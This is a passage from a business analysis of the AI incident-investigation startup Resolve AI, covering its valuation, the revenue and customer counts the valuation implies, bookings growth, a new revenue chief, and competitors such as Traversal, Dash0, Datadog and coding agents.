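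This is 1,500 times cheaper than Resolve AI's estimate of $60 per alert, because the work is much simpler. The team's agent deals with common Kubernetes faults, such as a program running out of memory, and the $12 doesn't include the time engineers spent setting it up. It would probably do poorly on a failure that spreads through dozens of services. But many companies get mostly simple alerts and have little reason to spend a million dollars handling them.

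A company can also build its own tools and buy Resolve AI's, as Salesforce does. Xanthos told VentureBeat that a company's general-purpose agent can call Resolve AI's agent when it needs to debug something. The customer then pays only for the hard investigations, which makes the product easier to sell but may keep contracts smaller.

### What revenue the price requires

Investors often compare young software companies by dividing the valuation by annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of subscriptions at their current rate. Resolve AI has not announced its ARR. Taking the headline valuations at face value, three possible amounts show how much the answer matters:

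| Annual revenue | Multiple at $1 billion | Multiple at $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 200 | 300 |
| $15 million | 67 | 100 |
| $50 million | 20 | 30 |

A $1 billion valuation would be high but understandable for a fast-growing company with $50 million in revenue. If revenue were $5 million, nearly all of the valuation would depend on customers Resolve AI doesn't have yet.

Suppose the market eventually values Resolve AI at 15 times revenue, as it might a successful software company that is still growing well. It would then need about $67 million of revenue to be worth $1 billion and $100 million to be worth $1.5 billion. A company with $15 million of revenue would reach $100 million in a little under three years if its revenue doubled every year.

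At that point the April investors would only break even. For them to earn 25% a year for five years, the company would have to be worth about $4.6 billion by 2031. That would require annual revenue of $305 million at a multiple of 15, or about $458 million if the multiple fell to 10. Issuing new shares along the way would raise these targets.

Lightspeed wrote in February that Resolve AI was "commanding high six- and seven-figure ACVs". An ACV, or annual contract value, is what one customer's contract is worth per year. With contracts of that size, the number of customers the company needs is not enormous:

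| Average contract | Customers for $67 million | Customers for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $700,000 | 96 | 143 |
| $1 million | 67 | 100 |
| $2 million | 34 | 50 |

Since 2024 the company has named at least nine customers: Coinbase, DoorDash, MongoDB, MSCI, Salesforce, Zscaler, DataStax, Autodesk and Gametime. If each paid $1 million a year, the nine would bring in $9 million, and the $1 billion valuation in February would be 111 times that. This is only an illustration, because the company surely has customers it hasn't named, and some of the nine may pay much less, such as Gametime, which has a little over 60 services. Lightspeed also doesn't say whether it was describing a typical contract or the largest ones.

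The evidence that early users stay is better. Durkosh writes that every company that helped Resolve AI design the product became a paying customer within a year, and that several large enterprises then signed on after months of controlled trials. He gives no number, and these partners are more loyal than ordinary customers because they helped shape the product. The months of trials also make each large sale slow.

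### Bookings and a sales chief

On 17 August 2026 Resolve AI appointed Jason Forget as president and its first chief revenue officer, in charge of all its commercial work. He came from the database company Cockroach Labs, where he had held the same two jobs. Resolve AI says he has helped several software companies grow, at sizes ranging from less than $1 million to more than $350 million in annual recurring revenue. Resolve AI would have to reach roughly the top of that range to give its April investors a good return.

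Companies often make this kind of appointment when the founders can no longer handle the important sales themselves. Xanthos said the next phase was about "broad enterprise adoption", which will differ from selling to technology companies that already know him. A bank or a carmaker may need more help connecting its tools and may never have heard of an AI SRE.

The company's best evidence of growth, from the same announcement, is that new bookings (the value of newly signed contracts) rose 128% from the first quarter to the second. The second quarter also brought in more new business than the previous two combined. If first-quarter bookings are set at 100, second-quarter bookings were 228, so those in the last quarter of 2025 were below 128. They could still have been higher than the first quarter's, in which case part of the jump was a recovery from a slow start to the year.

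The percentages are consistent with bookings growing from $2 million to $4.6 million or from $10 million to $22.8 million. Bookings can also include several years of payments, and revenue from credits depends on how quickly customers use them. One strong quarter is encouraging, but investors would want to see whether the customers from 2025 bought more credits when their first ones ran out.

The August customer list included the design software company Autodesk for the first time but left out Salesforce and MongoDB, which were both on the February list. Salesforce's venture arm had invested only four months earlier, so the omission probably means little. In September, Resolve AI released its plugin for coding agents, which gives the new sales team another way to reach engineers who aren't on call.

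### What each competitor controls

Resolve AI's competitors differ most in what they already have when they approach a customer:

| Competitor | What it controls | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Traversal | Its map of production and its search method | Access to customers' telemetry tools |
| Dash0 | The telemetry that clients send to it | Clients willing to move their telemetry |
| Datadog, Splunk, Grafana Labs | Telemetry and the screens engineers use every day | Data that customers keep elsewhere |
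| Cloud providers | The machines, permissions and records of changes | Data from other clouds and outside tools |
| General coding agents | The place where engineers write and edit code | Access to production |

Traversal, based in New York, is the competitor most similar to Resolve AI. It announced on 3 November 2026 that it had raised $120 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to Dina (2026), in *Traversal raises $120M at $1B valuation for its AI reliability agents*. Kleiner Perkins, Redpoint Ventures and Khosla Ventures co-led the round, which brought the company's total funding to $173 million. Traversal makes the same argument as Resolve AI about AI-written code, and its chief executive, Anish Agarwal, told Forbes that such software also breaks "in fundamentally new ways".

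The products are also similar. Traversal builds a map from telemetry, code and release history, starts investigating when an alert goes off, and passes what it learns to coding agents. It emphasises a search engine that tests thousands of possible causes at once, while Resolve AI uses a smaller number of investigators whose findings other agents check. Agarwal described a bank that gathered thousands of engineers because customers couldn't log in. The cause was a slow database, and when a similar problem occurred months later, Traversal's agents found it in five minutes. The agents had a somewhat easier task than the engineers, because the bank had already diagnosed a similar problem.

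Traversal reports that its ARR has grown ninefold since the start of 2026. Its valuation would equal 15 times revenue if ARR were now $67 million, which would mean it started the year at about $7.4 million. Its customers include PepsiCo, Nubank, DigitalOcean and American Express, whose venture arm invested in Traversal's round, as Salesforce's did in Resolve AI's. Because the two startups sell nearly the same product to the same kind of company, buyers can use an offer from one to negotiate a lower price from the other.

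Dash0, founded in 2023 with offices in Berlin and New York, stores and analyses telemetry itself, using the OpenTelemetry standard. GTAI's *Dash0 Secures Unicorn Status with USD 100 Million Funding Round* (2026) reports that it raised $110 million at a $1 billion valuation in March 2026, although the headline gives $100 million. Dash0 had more than 600 clients at the time, including Zalando and Taco Bell. To reach $67 million of revenue, it would need an average of about $110,000 from each, whereas Resolve AI needs far fewer customers, each paying much more.

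Dash0 can also compete for money that companies already spend. GTAI puts observability at up to 20% of cloud spending, so a client that switches to Dash0 may get the agents and a lower bill. Clients pay for Resolve AI on top of their existing tools, so it has to show that the savings justify the price.

The last announced valuations of Resolve AI, Traversal and Dash0 add up to $3.5 billion. At 15 times revenue, the three would need $233 million in combined annual revenue to justify those valuations, and more to give their investors a return. Dash0 would earn much of its share by storing telemetry, but reaching the total would still require customers to spend heavily on this work and established vendors to leave enough of the market for all three.

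### Access to data and reach across tools

The established vendors' main advantage is that they already store the data used to investigate incidents. Datadog claims to have the industry's largest set of production telemetry. It developed its investigation agent against thousands of real incidents, according to Datadog's *Bits Investigation*. Its customers can add the agent without a new supplier, security review or set of connections. Splunk offers agents that guide engineers to likely causes, and says direct repairs may come later. Grafana Labs also has an assistant.

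Resolve AI, by contrast, depends on interfaces that its competitors own. Sahota and Krovvidi warn companies that a home-built agent drives up observability bills because it sends many queries through the same metered interfaces that engineers use. Resolve AI's agents must use those interfaces too. Datadog or Splunk could raise the price of queries or limit how many an outside agent may send. Customers would object, since their own engineers and scripts need the same access, but even a modest price increase would make an independent agent more expensive than the vendor's own.

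Resolve AI has an advantage because the evidence for a serious incident is rarely all in one tool. In the shop's case, the trace and the connection count might be in Datadog, the edited setting in GitHub and the explanation for the edit in a Slack conversation. An agent with only the telemetry could report that the connections fell from 50 to 10 at 14:00, but it couldn't identify the edit. Large companies often have several observability tools, sometimes because they bought other companies, and no vendor has much incentive to make its agent excellent at searching a competitor's data.

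This advantage is limited, because Traversal has it too and an established vendor can build connections to GitHub and Slack far more easily than a startup can assemble years of telemetry. OpenTelemetry makes it easier for customers to send new data to several tools, although it doesn't move old data out of the tool that stores it. But the companies with the most scattered tools are often large enough to afford million-dollar contracts, and Resolve AI needs perhaps a hundred such customers.

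The big cloud providers have also announced AI tools for operations, according to VentureBeat. They start from an even stronger position because they run the machines, decide what an agent may do to them, and hold the records of most changes. Their agents are convenient for a company that runs everything in one cloud, but less useful when the fault lies in another cloud or with an outside payment processor.

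When VentureBeat asked Xanthos about Datadog, the incident-management company PagerDuty and the cloud providers, he pointed to his team's record in observability and its AI lab, and doubted that any other company had both. That may well be true of the startups, but Google and Microsoft have far larger AI labs and run enormous production systems.

General coding agents may be the hardest competitors for Resolve AI to fend off. Claude Code and Codex diagnosed faults better than a specialised research agent in SREGym's tests, and many engineers already have one of them open all day. Resolve AI treats them as partners through its plugin, but if Anthropic gave Claude Code its own persistent map of a company's services, Resolve AI would be competing with one of its model suppliers.
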